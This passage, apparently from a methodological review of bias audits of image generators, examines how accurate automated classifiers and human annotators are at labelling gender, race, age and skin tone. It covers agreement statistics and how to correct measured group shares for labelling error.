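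FairFace was much more accurate on the same pictures, labelling 91.3% of the unhappy women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women. A third classifier, InsightFace, did so for only 28.5%. On the newer model's faces for "unhappy" Black women, InsightFace was right 1% of the time.

These results also weaken the common argument that labels are reliable when classifiers agree. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found close agreement among their three classifiers (0.94 after correcting for chance, for both race and gender) and treat it as independent support for the labels. On the unhappy women, however, DeepFace and InsightFace must both have labeled at least 60% of the faces as men. A majority vote among the three classifiers would have mislabeled most of these women, with FairFace outvoted.

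Gender errors this lopsided can make a balanced system look heavily male. They would be especially misleading in an audit that compares emotions, because the auditor could mistake DeepFace's response to a frown for a change in who the system draws. The error rate varies, though. In a small check by eye, Gupta and Brown found few wrong gender labels from DeepFace on their Stable Diffusion images. An auditor using DeepFace needs a similar check on the images being audited, with enough women to reveal this kind of error.

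### When the prompt supplies the right answer

Both of these tests take the expected label from the prompt. If the prompt specifies a woman, the expected label is "woman", even if the picture shows a man. This saves the cost of human labelling, but it mixes the generator's errors with the classifier's, because a classifier that correctly labels the man is marked wrong.

For an attribute with two categories, let g be the share of images in which the generator draws what the prompt asked for, and a the share in which the classifier's label matches what viewers see. If the two kinds of error are independent, then:

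Measured accuracy = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − a)

If the generator follows 90% of the prompts and the classifier agrees with viewers 98% of the time, the classifier's accuracy measured against the prompts is 0.882 + 0.002, or 88.4%. The second term covers images in which both are wrong and the errors cancel. Most of the apparent classifier errors would be cases where the generator didn't follow the prompt.

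Generators sometimes show a different gender from the one requested. Lian and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for men and women in 34 occupations, then picked the five prompts whose images matched worst according to CLIP. Three people checked the 500 images from those prompts, and only 75.4% showed the requested gender. The failure rate was probably lower in the images used by Doh and colleagues, who did not ask for occupations, because Lian and colleagues deliberately selected the worst cases.

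The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 with neutral prompts and with prompts that requested or contradicted a stereotype. When prompts contradicted the stereotype, 4.1% of images still showed it in cases where the model's neutral images never did, compared with 47.6% in cases where they always did. A classifier test that takes its correct labels from prompts such as "a woman mover" would therefore count many correctly labelled men as classifier errors.

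A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, because a low score can come from errors by either the generator or the annotator. FairFace and CLIP matched the requested gender on more than 99% of the October faces, which could hardly happen unless the generators had followed nearly every request, so DeepFace's gender errors on those faces must be almost entirely its own. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 was asked for unhappy women, DeepFace labelled 88.7% of the faces as men and FairFace labelled 8.7% as men, so the two disagreed on at least 80% of them. The generator may have drawn some men by mistake, but that cannot explain why the two annotators disagreed about the same picture. Without human labels, we can't be certain that FairFace was right, but its near-perfect record on gender elsewhere makes that much more likely.

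Prompts that name a group may also produce pictures that are unusually easy to label. A system asked for "a Black woman" may make both attributes obvious, whereas one asked for "a doctor" may draw someone whose race is hard to place. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this difference and tests its annotator on both kinds of prompt. Since diversity audits rely on neutral prompts, accuracy measured on prompts that name a group is probably an upper estimate of an annotator's accuracy in those audits.

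### Vision-language judges compared with people

Luo and colleagues used human labels instead of prompts as the standard. Their scheme had two sexes, four races (white, Black, East Asian and South Asian) and three age groups, divided at about 30 and 60. They assembled 1,000 generated images covering every group. Ten trained annotators, of African, European, Latin American, Chinese, Malaysian and Indian backgrounds, labelled the main person in each image and checked one another's work.

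| Model | Sex | Race | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, fine-tuned | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

CLIP and MiniCPM-V-2 had almost no ability to judge age, with accuracy close to the one-third or so that guessing would achieve if the age groups were equally common. MiniCPM-V-2's successor, MiniCPM-V-2.5, was nearly twice as accurate on age but almost ten percentage points less accurate on race. An auditor therefore has to check accuracy on each attribute separately, and again after changing models.

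CLIP's 71.4% for race is far below the 95.3% in the October test, although both used four similar categories. One likely reason is that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön gave CLIP cropped faces, while Luo and colleagues used whole images and labelled the main subject, so clothing and background could affect the match. The studies also used different images and different sources for the correct labels, and possibly different versions of CLIP.

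Fine-tuning InternVL on 195,028 images from FairFace produced the largest improvement, raising its accuracy on race by 24 points and on age by 13. This is strong evidence that a small judge trained for the task can match human labels on these categories. The test could not show that the model surpassed human consensus in ambiguous cases, as Luo and colleagues also claim, because it counted any departure from the human labels as an error.

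BLIP-2 did well on sex in this comparison, but it may be less dependable for measuring how skewed a set of images is. Lian and colleagues used it to label perceived gender in images of 34 occupations, then had three people relabel the images for the five occupations that were most skewed by BLIP-2's labels. After their debiasing method was applied, the average distance from an even split was 28 percentage points across all 34 occupations by BLIP-2's labels, and 20 points across the five by the human labels. The five most skewed occupations cannot be less skewed than the average of all 34, so either BLIP-2's labels exaggerated their skew, or Lian and colleagues picked the five from the images made before debiasing. Relabelling only the extreme cases also cannot reveal occupations whose skew BLIP-2 missed.

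In *ContextBias*, GPT-5-mini fills in a 30-item form about each image, covering the scene, camera angle, objects and people. To test it, Kolli and colleagues took 1,200 images from four generators, in sets of ten. Three human annotators answered 23 questions about each set, counting how many of the ten images showed each feature. GPT-5-mini's answers matched the human consensus 82.6% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. The annotators agreed with one another more closely, with an average kappa of 0.91.

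Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement rate of 82.6% gives a kappa of 0.82 only if chance agreement is about 2%, whereas chance agreement on gender would be 50% if two genders were equally common. The published kappa therefore describes the whole form, in which most questions had many possible answers, and doesn't show how well the judge labels race. Counting over sets of ten also lets errors cancel, since a judge that mistakes one woman for a man and one man for a woman still reports the right totals.

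Kolli and colleagues also tested the judge using the attribute requested in each prompt as the correct label. The judge detected that attribute in 90.2% of images on average, with rates of 92.1% for Stable Diffusion XL and 86.4% for FLUX.1. The same judge labeled both models' images, so either FLUX.1 followed the prompts less often or its images were harder to classify.

This check is weak evidence for audits of stereotypes because Kolli and colleagues built the prompts from the attributes that the generators already associated most strongly with each job, as in "a photo of a male bartender". A judge could have scored well by ignoring the picture and guessing the usual gender for the job. They acknowledge that GPT-5-mini's own assumptions about occupations might influence its answers. Testing it on images of female bartenders as well would show how large that influence is.

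### How judges differ when they can answer "neither"

Dai and colleagues used vision-language judges in two ways in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. In one, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 rated how strongly each image showed a given stereotype, from 0 to 5. Twelve people rated 300 of the same images, three images from each of 100 scenes, without knowing which prompt had produced them. Their ratings correlated with Qwen3-VL's at 0.76 and with Gemma-4's at 0.78.

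The people's ratings correlated with one another at only 0.65. A model can agree with people's average ratings better than individuals agree with one another, because averaging removes individual quirks. Easy cases also raise the correlations. A third of the images came from prompts that requested the stereotype and another third from prompts that contradicted it, and people gave these groups average ratings of 3.78 and 1.60. A model could achieve much of its correlation by telling these two groups apart, even if it were not good at rating the less obvious images from neutral prompts.

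For the second task, Dai and colleagues had Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 choose one of two contrasted attributes or "neither". They have no human comparison for these labels, and the correlations above do not cover GPT-5.4.

The default rate, meaning the share of images from neutral prompts that showed the stereotype, differed greatly between the two judges. For Qwen-Image, it was 52.5% with Qwen3-VL as the judge and 37.0% with GPT-5.4. The judges chose opposite attributes for only 0.8% of images. The rates differed because GPT-5.4 labeled 60% of the images "neither", while Qwen3-VL did so for about 42%. When those images are excluded, the stereotype accounts for 91% of the rest under either judge.

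The judges' labels skew in the same direction, but the judges differ in how often they label a picture inconclusive. If an audit reported only the default rate, the same system would look much less stereotyped under GPT-5.4. Reporting the share of "neither" answers as well would show why. Both rates come from the benchmark's deliberately hard scenes and would be lower on ordinary prompts.

The choice of judge matters less for the finding that requests against a stereotype fail more often. According to Qwen3-VL, 72.0% of requests that matched the stereotype succeeded, compared with 48.1% of requests that contradicted it. The gap also grew with the strength of the default when GPT-5.4 labelled the images, so the pattern is probably not just a quirk of Qwen3-VL. It could still partly reflect a bias that both judges share, such as a tendency to label anyone carrying furniture as a man.

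Both judges failed on some attributes. To find these, Dai and colleagues checked how often the two opposite requests both succeeded from the same starting noise. This should happen often if a system can draw each attribute and a judge can recognise it. They also counted the "neither" answers for neutral prompts. Each table cell gives Qwen3-VL's result first and GPT-5.4's second.

| Type of attribute | Both requests succeeded | "Neither" for neutral prompts |
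|---|---|---|
| Age | 57% / 49% | 39% / 51% |
| Gender | 53% / 44% | 27% / 44% |
| Race | 35% / 27% | 52% / 67% |
| Religion | 20% / 15% | 55% / 69% |
| Socioeconomic status | 12% / 5% | 72% / 83% |
| Sexual orientation | 8% / 5% | 91% / 95% |
| Nationality | 7% / 4% | 86% / 93% |
| Disability | 6% / 4% | 87% / 96% |

Dai and colleagues treat the last four types as unreadable. For race, "neither" can mean that the person belongs to a third group. A picture may show no sign of sexual orientation or of a disability such as autism. A better judge would not help, and one that answered confidently would have to rely on stereotypes.

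### The objection to classifying appearance

The same concern applies to attributes that models label with high accuracy. A classifier with two genders and a short list of races treats gender and race as fixed properties that anyone can read from a face. It cannot record that someone looks androgynous or mixed-race. Doh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own study, which used two genders and three races. Kolli and colleagues add that such categories are socially constructed and can themselves carry stereotypes.

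Researchers often choose short lists of categories for practical reasons. Luo and colleagues used two sexes because they knew of no reliable way to infer a non-binary identity from appearance. They left out Latino people because the term covers people of many appearances, so a visual label would depend on stereotypes. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön restricted their categories to those that classifiers can label reliably and that existing datasets include.

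These are good reasons not to guess, but omitting categories limits what an audit can detect. An audit without a Latino category cannot show that a system never draws Latino people. An audit with only two genders gives a perfect score to a system that draws equal numbers of very masculine men and very feminine women and nobody in between. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because even a classifier that is 100% accurate can only assign the categories it has.

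Auditors can reply that perceived attributes are the right thing to measure because viewers respond to them. Someone who sees 20 generated pilots who all look like men will form an impression from their looks. Research on image search supports this. According to Yamani and Baslyman's review, the gender and race of the people in search results for an occupation affected participants' beliefs about the real workforce, their interest in the job and whether they expected to be valued in it. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön say that generated images also shift beliefs, but the study they cite is of online images. The effect probably carries over to generated images, since viewers see a picture either way.

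The reply is a convincing defence of recording appearance. If viewers' impressions are what matter, labels should be tested against those impressions, not against the prompt or another classifier. The reply does not justify forcing every face into one of two genders, because viewers are sometimes unsure, and Kolli and colleagues point out that perceptions vary between people and cultures. An annotator that may answer "unclear" can record some of this uncertainty if the audit keeps that answer. The *BiasIG* procedure discards images that the judge repeatedly fails to label, so the people who fit its categories least well are the most likely to be missing from the results.

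## Human annotators: what their labels mean and where they differ

If labels should match viewers' impressions, an auditor has to decide which viewers to ask. A label such as "Latino" records how a generated face looks to one person, and another careful person may choose "Middle Eastern".

Who to ask, and what a disagreement means, depends on the job. Audits give human annotators three different ones:

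| Job | Whose judgement counts | What disagreement usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an attribute, such as apparent gender | People like those who will see the images | Some careless errors, and some faces that really are ambiguous |
| Judging whether an image represents them | Members of the group shown | Real differences between people, which an average hides |
| Judging quality | Any careful viewer for visible faults, the intended audience for appeal | Mostly error for faults, mostly taste for appeal |

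Inclusion and quality are hard to score separately. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, representatives of disability organisations could not consistently separate how well an image represented their community from how well it was drawn. They also found it difficult to compare images that failed in different ways, so the researchers asked for one overall rating per image. An audit that scores inclusion and quality separately may therefore penalise the same flaw, such as a deformed hand, in both scores.

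The researchers justify using only one rater per community on the grounds that each representative had consulted members and so had the authority to speak for them. A volunteer who simply belongs to a group gives only their own views.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators label the apparent gender of 100 generated pilots.

| | B says man | B says woman |
|---|---|---|
| A says man | 88 | 4 |
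| A says woman | 4 | 4 |

They agree on 92 images. But each of them labels 92% of the pilots as men, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random in those proportions. Chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.853. Cohen's kappa is therefore:

κ = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46

If the pilots were evenly split and the annotators still agreed on 92 images, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84.

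The low kappa points to a real problem, because the annotators agreed on only four of the 12 images in which at least one of them saw a woman. However, each annotator counted eight women, so their labels would give the system the same diversity score. A low kappa means that the labels of individual images are doubtful, which may or may not affect the totals.

In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), two coders labelled people in videos from OpenAI's Sora 2. They agreed on age 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 because 88% of the figures were coded as 20 to 30. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators agreed on gender in 95.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.776. Audits should report the raw agreement, the kappa and the share of each label, because each is hard to interpret alone.

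Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. Krippendorff's alpha also works for any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels and can treat a near miss as a smaller error:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose annotator A gives five faces the tones 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the ten-tone Monk scale, and annotator B gives them 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. They never agree exactly. If every mismatch counts as a full disagreement, alpha is 0. If disagreement is the square of the gap between the two tones, the observed disagreement is 1 and the expected disagreement, averaged over all pairs of the ten labels, is 18.3, so alpha is 0.95.

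*Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), a dataset of faces labelled on the Monk scale, reports figures almost this far apart. Its annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time, and alpha was 0.935. Such a high alpha shows that the annotators put faces in nearly the same order from light to dark. They could still differ by a consistent shift, like B's habit of choosing one tone lighter than A, which would make a whole set of images look lighter.

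Annotators agree more about gender than about race. *EquiSteer* (2026) tested a method for balancing the people in generated images, and *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) examined how DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 depict five occupations. The table compares the kappas from these two papers with those from the Sora 2 study.

| Study | Annotators | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EquiSteer* | 2 | At least 0.98 | 0.71–0.73 |
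| *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* | 4 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* | 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The Sora 2 researchers attributed their annotators' low agreement on race to the many figures who looked biracial or ethnically ambiguous, and they left race out of their analysis. This avoided conclusions based on unreliable labels but left the study with no findings on race. Reporting the share of ambiguous figures would have kept some information.

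Agreement about quality is much lower. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tests how well generated images meet cultural expectations in different countries, Fleiss' kappa for image quality ranged from 0.157 to 0.341. These figures measure agreement among people in the same country, so they do not include the regional differences in taste that Hall and colleagues found.

### Labels that start from a model's answer

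In Yamani and Baslyman's audit, the first author corrected DeepFace's labels and the second checked a random selection. Starting from DeepFace's labels pulled their answers towards the model's. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, where people stay close to the first plausible answer they see.

Some of the effect on age comes from the procedure itself. The reviewer did not correct errors of up to five years, so some of DeepFace's underestimates stayed in the corrected data. These errors matter little for inclusion, because a five-year error changes an age score by at most 0.1.

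The effect on race could be larger. DeepFace labelled too many people as white. If the reviewer let doubtful cases stand, the corrected labels also overstate the share of white people, and the corrected diversity score is probably too low. Estimating this error would require labelling the images from scratch.

An experiment on text shows how strong anchoring can be. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, while others worked unaided. Those who saw suggestions accepted so many that the distribution of labels changed significantly. The models also scored significantly higher when tested against these labels as the correct answers.

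The suggestions did not save time either. On the main set of excerpts, workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although workers spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better.

The themes in a conversation are more ambiguous than most faces, so the experiment probably overstates the effect on obvious faces. A reviewer would notice if DeepFace labelled a bearded man as a woman. But a suggested label could sway a reviewer as easily on a face that could be Latino or Middle Eastern as on a vague remark about vaccines.

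Auditors can still use a model's labels if annotators answer first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what text reveals about its speaker, shows annotators the model's answer only after they have made their own judgement. This helps catch omissions. For example, the model flagged "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker, which the annotators had missed.

### Skin tone and where annotators live

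Skin tone labels provide the clearest evidence that location affects how people label appearance. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) used 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting. Five trained annotators in each of five countries (India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana) matched each image to the Monk scale. The sociologist Ellis Monk, who created the scale, provided the reference labels.

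Annotators within each country agreed closely. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the people pictured rather than the annotators, was between 0.86 and 0.94. The median rating across all countries was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. But the ratings differed systematically between countries. An auditor who hired annotators in only one country would see high agreement and no sign of any bias those annotators shared.

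Schumann and colleagues also compared five professional photographers in India with five in the United States. For one person, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans chose 5 to 7. The two groups differed significantly on only three of the dozens of images tested, and one or two such differences could occur by chance. The five-country study is better evidence that regional differences exist, though the medians suggest that they are usually small.

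An annotator's profession can also affect their labels. In a pilot study, dermatologists tended to estimate the colour of skin hidden under clothing, as they would for a patient. Photographers judged the visible skin and allowed for the lighting, which is closer to what an audit needs.

Task design also affects annotators' answers. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, asked 165 people in the United States to mark a range of possible skin tones for each image. Annotators agreed more when shown a face than when shown only a patch of skin. A face gives annotators more information, but it also lets them infer skin tone from race, so some of their agreement may come from shared stereotypes. *Skin Tone in the Wild* used a ten-page protocol that forbade such inferences.

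Barrett and colleagues found that reversing the skin-tone scale, so that it ran from dark to light, changed how certain their annotators were. The annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect, but 78% of them were white, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The researchers also reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that used skin-tone labels. Only nine described the labelling process in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people had each skin tone.

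### Who says an image includes them

Measuring inclusion directly requires answers from the people an image is supposed to include. Yamani and Baslyman shared a questionnaire on social media and received 51 responses: 44 from Middle Eastern people, three from Black people, three from South Asian people and one from a white person. Respondents counted usable images and said whether the best match in each set shared their age, their gender, both or neither. A set scored 1 for both, 0.5 for one and 0 for neither.

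The researchers used only the Middle Eastern answers to check their personas because so few people from other groups responded. The survey and the personas produced similar rankings of the six occupations, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82, but the survey scores averaged 0.28, compared with 0.55 for the personas.

This may reflect the respondents' gender mix rather than real people being harder to please. Most of the Middle Eastern respondents were women, whereas half of the personas were male, and most of the images showed men. If 80% of the personas had been female, an all-male set that scored 0.46 would have scored 0.18, which is within the range of 0.12 to 0.26 that respondents gave the four lowest-scoring occupations. Giving the women's and men's average scores equal weight would have made the comparison fairer.

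The same study relied on a single Middle Eastern annotator to score relevance and quality for all six races. This is a problem even for relevance, which seems more objective, because an annotator who doesn't know what lawyers wear in India could mark an accurate picture as irrelevant. Images of Indian people were among those most likely to get low relevance scores.

In Mitchell and colleagues' study of stock photographs, online workers compared pairs of photo sets by either gender or skin tone. Sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive won the most comparisons on both questions, and sets designed to be neither won the fewest. Most viewers therefore seem to see diversity and inclusion as related.

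Women's answers matched the researchers' definitions more closely than men's. Men, but not women, tended to find the diverse but non-inclusive sets more inclusive than diverse. Women saw a large difference between diversity and inclusion only in the inclusive but non-diverse sets. Perhaps women more readily notice when an image includes women but gives them a passive or outdated role.

The study can't confirm this explanation. The workers judged whether a set was inclusive in general, not whether they felt included themselves. Some comparisons concerned skin tone. Mitchell and colleagues also report no statistical test of the difference between men and women. The 491 valid responses exclude people who gave inconsistent answers when a comparison was repeated in reverse order. This filter removes careless workers, but it may also remove people who found two sets hard to choose between.

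### Telling people what to compare

An auditor could ask annotators which of two sets of images looks more diverse, which avoids having to label each person. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works only if annotators know what kind of diversity to look for.

The test sets covered ten pairs of a concept and a factor that could vary, such as chairs and their material. In some sets the factor varied, and in others it stayed the same while something else changed. Annotators compared two sets and could choose either as more diverse, call them equally diverse or say they were unable to answer.

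When the question did not name the factor, annotators gave the expected answer for 30.0% of comparisons between sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight, about as often as if they had guessed. Naming the factor raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four, but only to 53.3% for sets of eight. Accuracy for sets of eight reached 77.9% when annotators also had to count the variations in each set before answering.

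People can be good at seeing diversity and still get these low scores, because the question was vague. Choosing a set with varied backgrounds over one with varied materials was a reasonable answer. Similarly, if an audit asks which set of doctors is more diverse, one annotator may compare genders while another compares ages.

In the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues used the counting method to compare five image generators on 86 pairs of concepts and factors. Five raters judged each comparison, and 20 people provided 24,591 annotations in total. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.8 for every pair of generators. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 were the most diverse. The automated Vendi Score matched the raters' choice of set in about 65% of comparisons, and in about 80% when the raters' counts differed by more than four.

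The prompts covered food, nature and manufactured objects, so the study did not test how well people compare sets of faces. An audit of images of people would also need a different counting question. Annotators would have to count the people in each group, because a set of seven men and one woman contains two genders, just as a set of four men and four women does.

One test set should have contained eight types of chair, but every annotator counted three or four because materials such as iron and aluminium looked alike. Wei and colleagues' raters had similar trouble telling Latino and Middle Eastern faces apart.

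### Background and judgements of harm

The largest study of how raters' backgrounds affect their judgements of generated images is *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), which collected safety ratings of 1,000 prompt-image pairs for a dataset called DIVE. The 637 raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. People from at least 20 of the groups rated each pair on how harmful it was to them and how harmful they thought others would find it.

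Overall agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers had deliberately favoured images that had split earlier raters, so agreement would be higher for ordinary images.

Raters' background had a small average effect. A randomly chosen woman has a 55% chance of rating the harm to herself higher than a randomly chosen man rates the harm to himself, where 50% would mean no difference. A randomly chosen Black rater has a 57% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen white rater. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters gave an average of 1.20 and white raters 0.77. The gaps narrowed when raters estimated how harmful others would find the images.

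Even small average differences between groups can change whether a particular image is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety checks by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would probably have passed. These images, about 6% of the set, are the kind that an audit of stereotypes needs to find.

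Raters trained in safety policy also missed many cases of bias that the wider pool considered harmful. Part of this gap comes from scoring each person's response by the higher of their two harm ratings. The researchers had no data on the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether training or background caused the rest.

Members of the same group often disagreed too. Agreement was highest within the group of Black raters aged 18 to 27, at 0.33, compared with 0.24 between them and other raters. This is strong evidence against treating one person as representative of a group. Yamani and Baslyman recommend at least one quality annotator per race, but with only one, an auditor could not tell whether a low score reflects the group's view or one person's.

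### Setting up the labelling

**Annotators should not see information that could suggest an answer.** For *EquiSteer*, two annotators independently labelled 600 images without seeing the classifier's predictions or knowing whether the debiasing method had been applied. An auditor should also hide any prompt that names a race or gender, because someone who has just read "an Indian doctor" is more likely to label the person in the image as Indian. To judge relevance, the annotator needs to know only the occupation.

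**Annotators should be able to answer "unclear" and say why.** In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), annotators first said whether a video showed a recognisable person, and could then answer "Other" or "Can't answer" for perceived gender and race. The DIVE questionnaire asked unsure raters whether the image was hard to make out or they lacked the cultural knowledge to judge it. With that information, an auditor can count unclear images against the generator and give the images that raters lacked the knowledge to judge to someone else.

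**Disputed images should stay in the results.** For *AnimalFarm* (2026), two annotators judged whether images of humanlike animals and other characters were hateful. They agreed on 96.0% of the images, with an alpha of 0.562. These figures imply that the rarer label applied to about 5% of images. But when a third annotator settled the disputed cases, each label accounted for at least a third of them. Discarding disputed images would therefore have removed a disproportionate share of the rarer category. In an audit, that category might be women among images of pilots.

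**Use more raters when they agree less.** If a single rating has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings:

Reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For skin tone, where r was at least 0.86 within each country, two raters would give 0.92. For the harm ratings in DIVE, treating the agreement of 0.24 as r, five raters would give only 0.61, and it would take about 25 to reach 0.89. More raters reduce random error but do not remove a bias they all share. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend at least two annotators in each of five regions for difficult images, or annotators from the region where people will use the system.

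**Studies should recruit raters by group and check who each group includes.** DIVE's researchers balanced its groups by setting a quota for each, whereas the 2024 questionnaire included whoever responded. But DIVE's "East Asian" group also included people registered as Middle Eastern, so the dataset can't be used to compare the two. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain, and their views may differ from those of people elsewhere.

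Asking a model to answer as a member of a group is not yet a good substitute for recruiting people from that group. When Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Gemma model each group's gender, age and ethnicity, its ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.23 with the real group's ratings. A larger model might do better, but an auditor would need real ratings from each group to find out.

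## Correcting scores for labelling errors

Auditors often hand-label a few hundred images and label thousands more with a classifier. The classifier's mistakes distort the measured share of each group, but auditors can use the hand labels to estimate and remove the distortion.

### Why an accurate classifier can give the wrong shares

A classifier that labels 97% of faces correctly can misstate the share of women by several percentage points. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) demonstrated this with StyleGAN2, an older face generator that takes no prompt. Human annotators labelled 64.2% of its faces as women. The classifier ResNet-18 correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men.

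Out of 1,000 such faces, 642 are women, and the classifier labels 34 of them as men. The other 358 are men, and it labels 6 of them as women. It therefore counts 614 women, because it loses 34 and gains only 6. In general:

Observed share = true share × h + (1 − true share) × e

Here h is the hit rate for the group, and e is the share of the other group that the classifier wrongly puts in it. For StyleGAN2, the formula gives 0.642 × 0.947 + 0.358 × 0.017 = 0.614. Teo and colleagues observed a share of 0.610. The small difference arises because they measured the hit rates on real photographs. With rates measured on the generated faces, the formula gives 0.609.

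An auditor who knows h and e can solve for the true share:

True share = (observed share − e) / (h − e)

For StyleGAN2, the corrected score is (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638, which is much closer to 0.642. Teo and colleagues call their method classifier error-aware measurement (CLEAM).

With these hit rates, the two kinds of error would cancel only if women made up 24% of the faces. If a classifier is equally accurate for both groups, the errors cancel only when women make up 50%, and any skewed generator looks more balanced than it is.

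### Tests on hand-labelled images

To test the correction, Teo and colleagues had online workers label about 9,000 faces from each of two generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, by gender and by whether the hair was black. They also collected gender labels for about 2,000 Stable Diffusion images.

Four classifiers, two face generators and two attributes gave 16 comparisons. The uncorrected estimates were off by 5.0% to 17.1% of the true share, and the corrected estimates by 0.15% to 1.8%. In the worst uncorrected case, the classifier VGG-16 labelled 53.2% of StyleGAN2's faces as women, which made the generator look nearly balanced. The published corrected figure is 63.6%, but the printed hit rates give 62.6%. Recalculating all 16 corrections from the printed rates raises the largest remaining error to 2.4%, still a large improvement.

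The published 95% confidence intervals are less reliable. Five of the 16 do not contain the hand-labelled share, when only about one should miss it. One likely reason is that they were calculated as if the hit rates were exact. If an auditor had measured the 94.7% hit rate on only 100 women, it would have a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. An error of that size would move the corrected share by 3 points, about as much as the correction itself.

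Bootstrapping can account for this uncertainty. The auditor repeatedly resamples both the audited images and the hand-labelled ones, recalculating the corrected share each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language-model judges and proposes a way to allocate hand labels that narrows the confidence interval.

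Teo and colleagues used CLIP as the classifier for Stable Diffusion, with hit rates of 99.8% for women and 97.5% for men. All four prompts began "A photo with the face of".

| Prompt ending | Women, by hand | Women, by CLIP | Corrected, as published | Corrected, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
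| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 54.6% |

The published corrections cannot be derived from the printed hit rates, although three of the four are consistent with a hit rate of 98% for men. After recalculation, the average error is 1.2% of the true share, compared with 5.8% before correction. The uncorrected errors are all under 2 percentage points, whereas changing "an individual" to "a person" raised the share of women by 36 points.

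Labelling errors matter more when the effect being measured is small. Teo and colleagues point out that some methods for reducing bias had reported improvements of less than 1%, well below the error they found. This objection is weaker if the classifier has the same hit rates on both systems, because correction then divides the gap between them by h − e and cannot change which system generates a larger share of women. For example, one method reduced the share of women from 72.7% to 68.0% in the uncorrected scores and from 73.8% to 69.0% in the corrected ones. The comparison becomes unreliable when the hit rates differ.

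### Six groups and a confusion matrix

With six races, it matters which wrong label an image receives. The auditor therefore needs a confusion matrix, M, which has one column per true race. Each column gives the shares of that race's images that receive each of the six labels. The relation and its solution are then:

Observed shares = M × true shares

True shares = M⁻¹ × observed shares

Teo and colleagues write out the version for three groups but did not test it, for lack of labelled data.

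Suppose a classifier never mislabels white, Asian, Black or Indian people. It labels 60% of Latino people correctly, 30% as Middle Eastern and 10% as white. It labels 60% of Middle Eastern people correctly, 30% as Latino and 10% as white.

| | White | Asian, Black and Indian (each) | Latino | Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 50% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Observed share | 52% | 10% | 10.5% | 7.5% |

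In this example, the correction can be done by hand. The classifier assigns 90% of images from the two confused groups to one of those two groups, so their observed total of 18% becomes 18 / 0.9 = 20%. It also shrinks the difference between their shares to 0.3 of its true size (0.6 − 0.3), so the observed difference of 3 points becomes 3 / 0.3 = 10 points. The corrected shares are therefore 15% and 5%.

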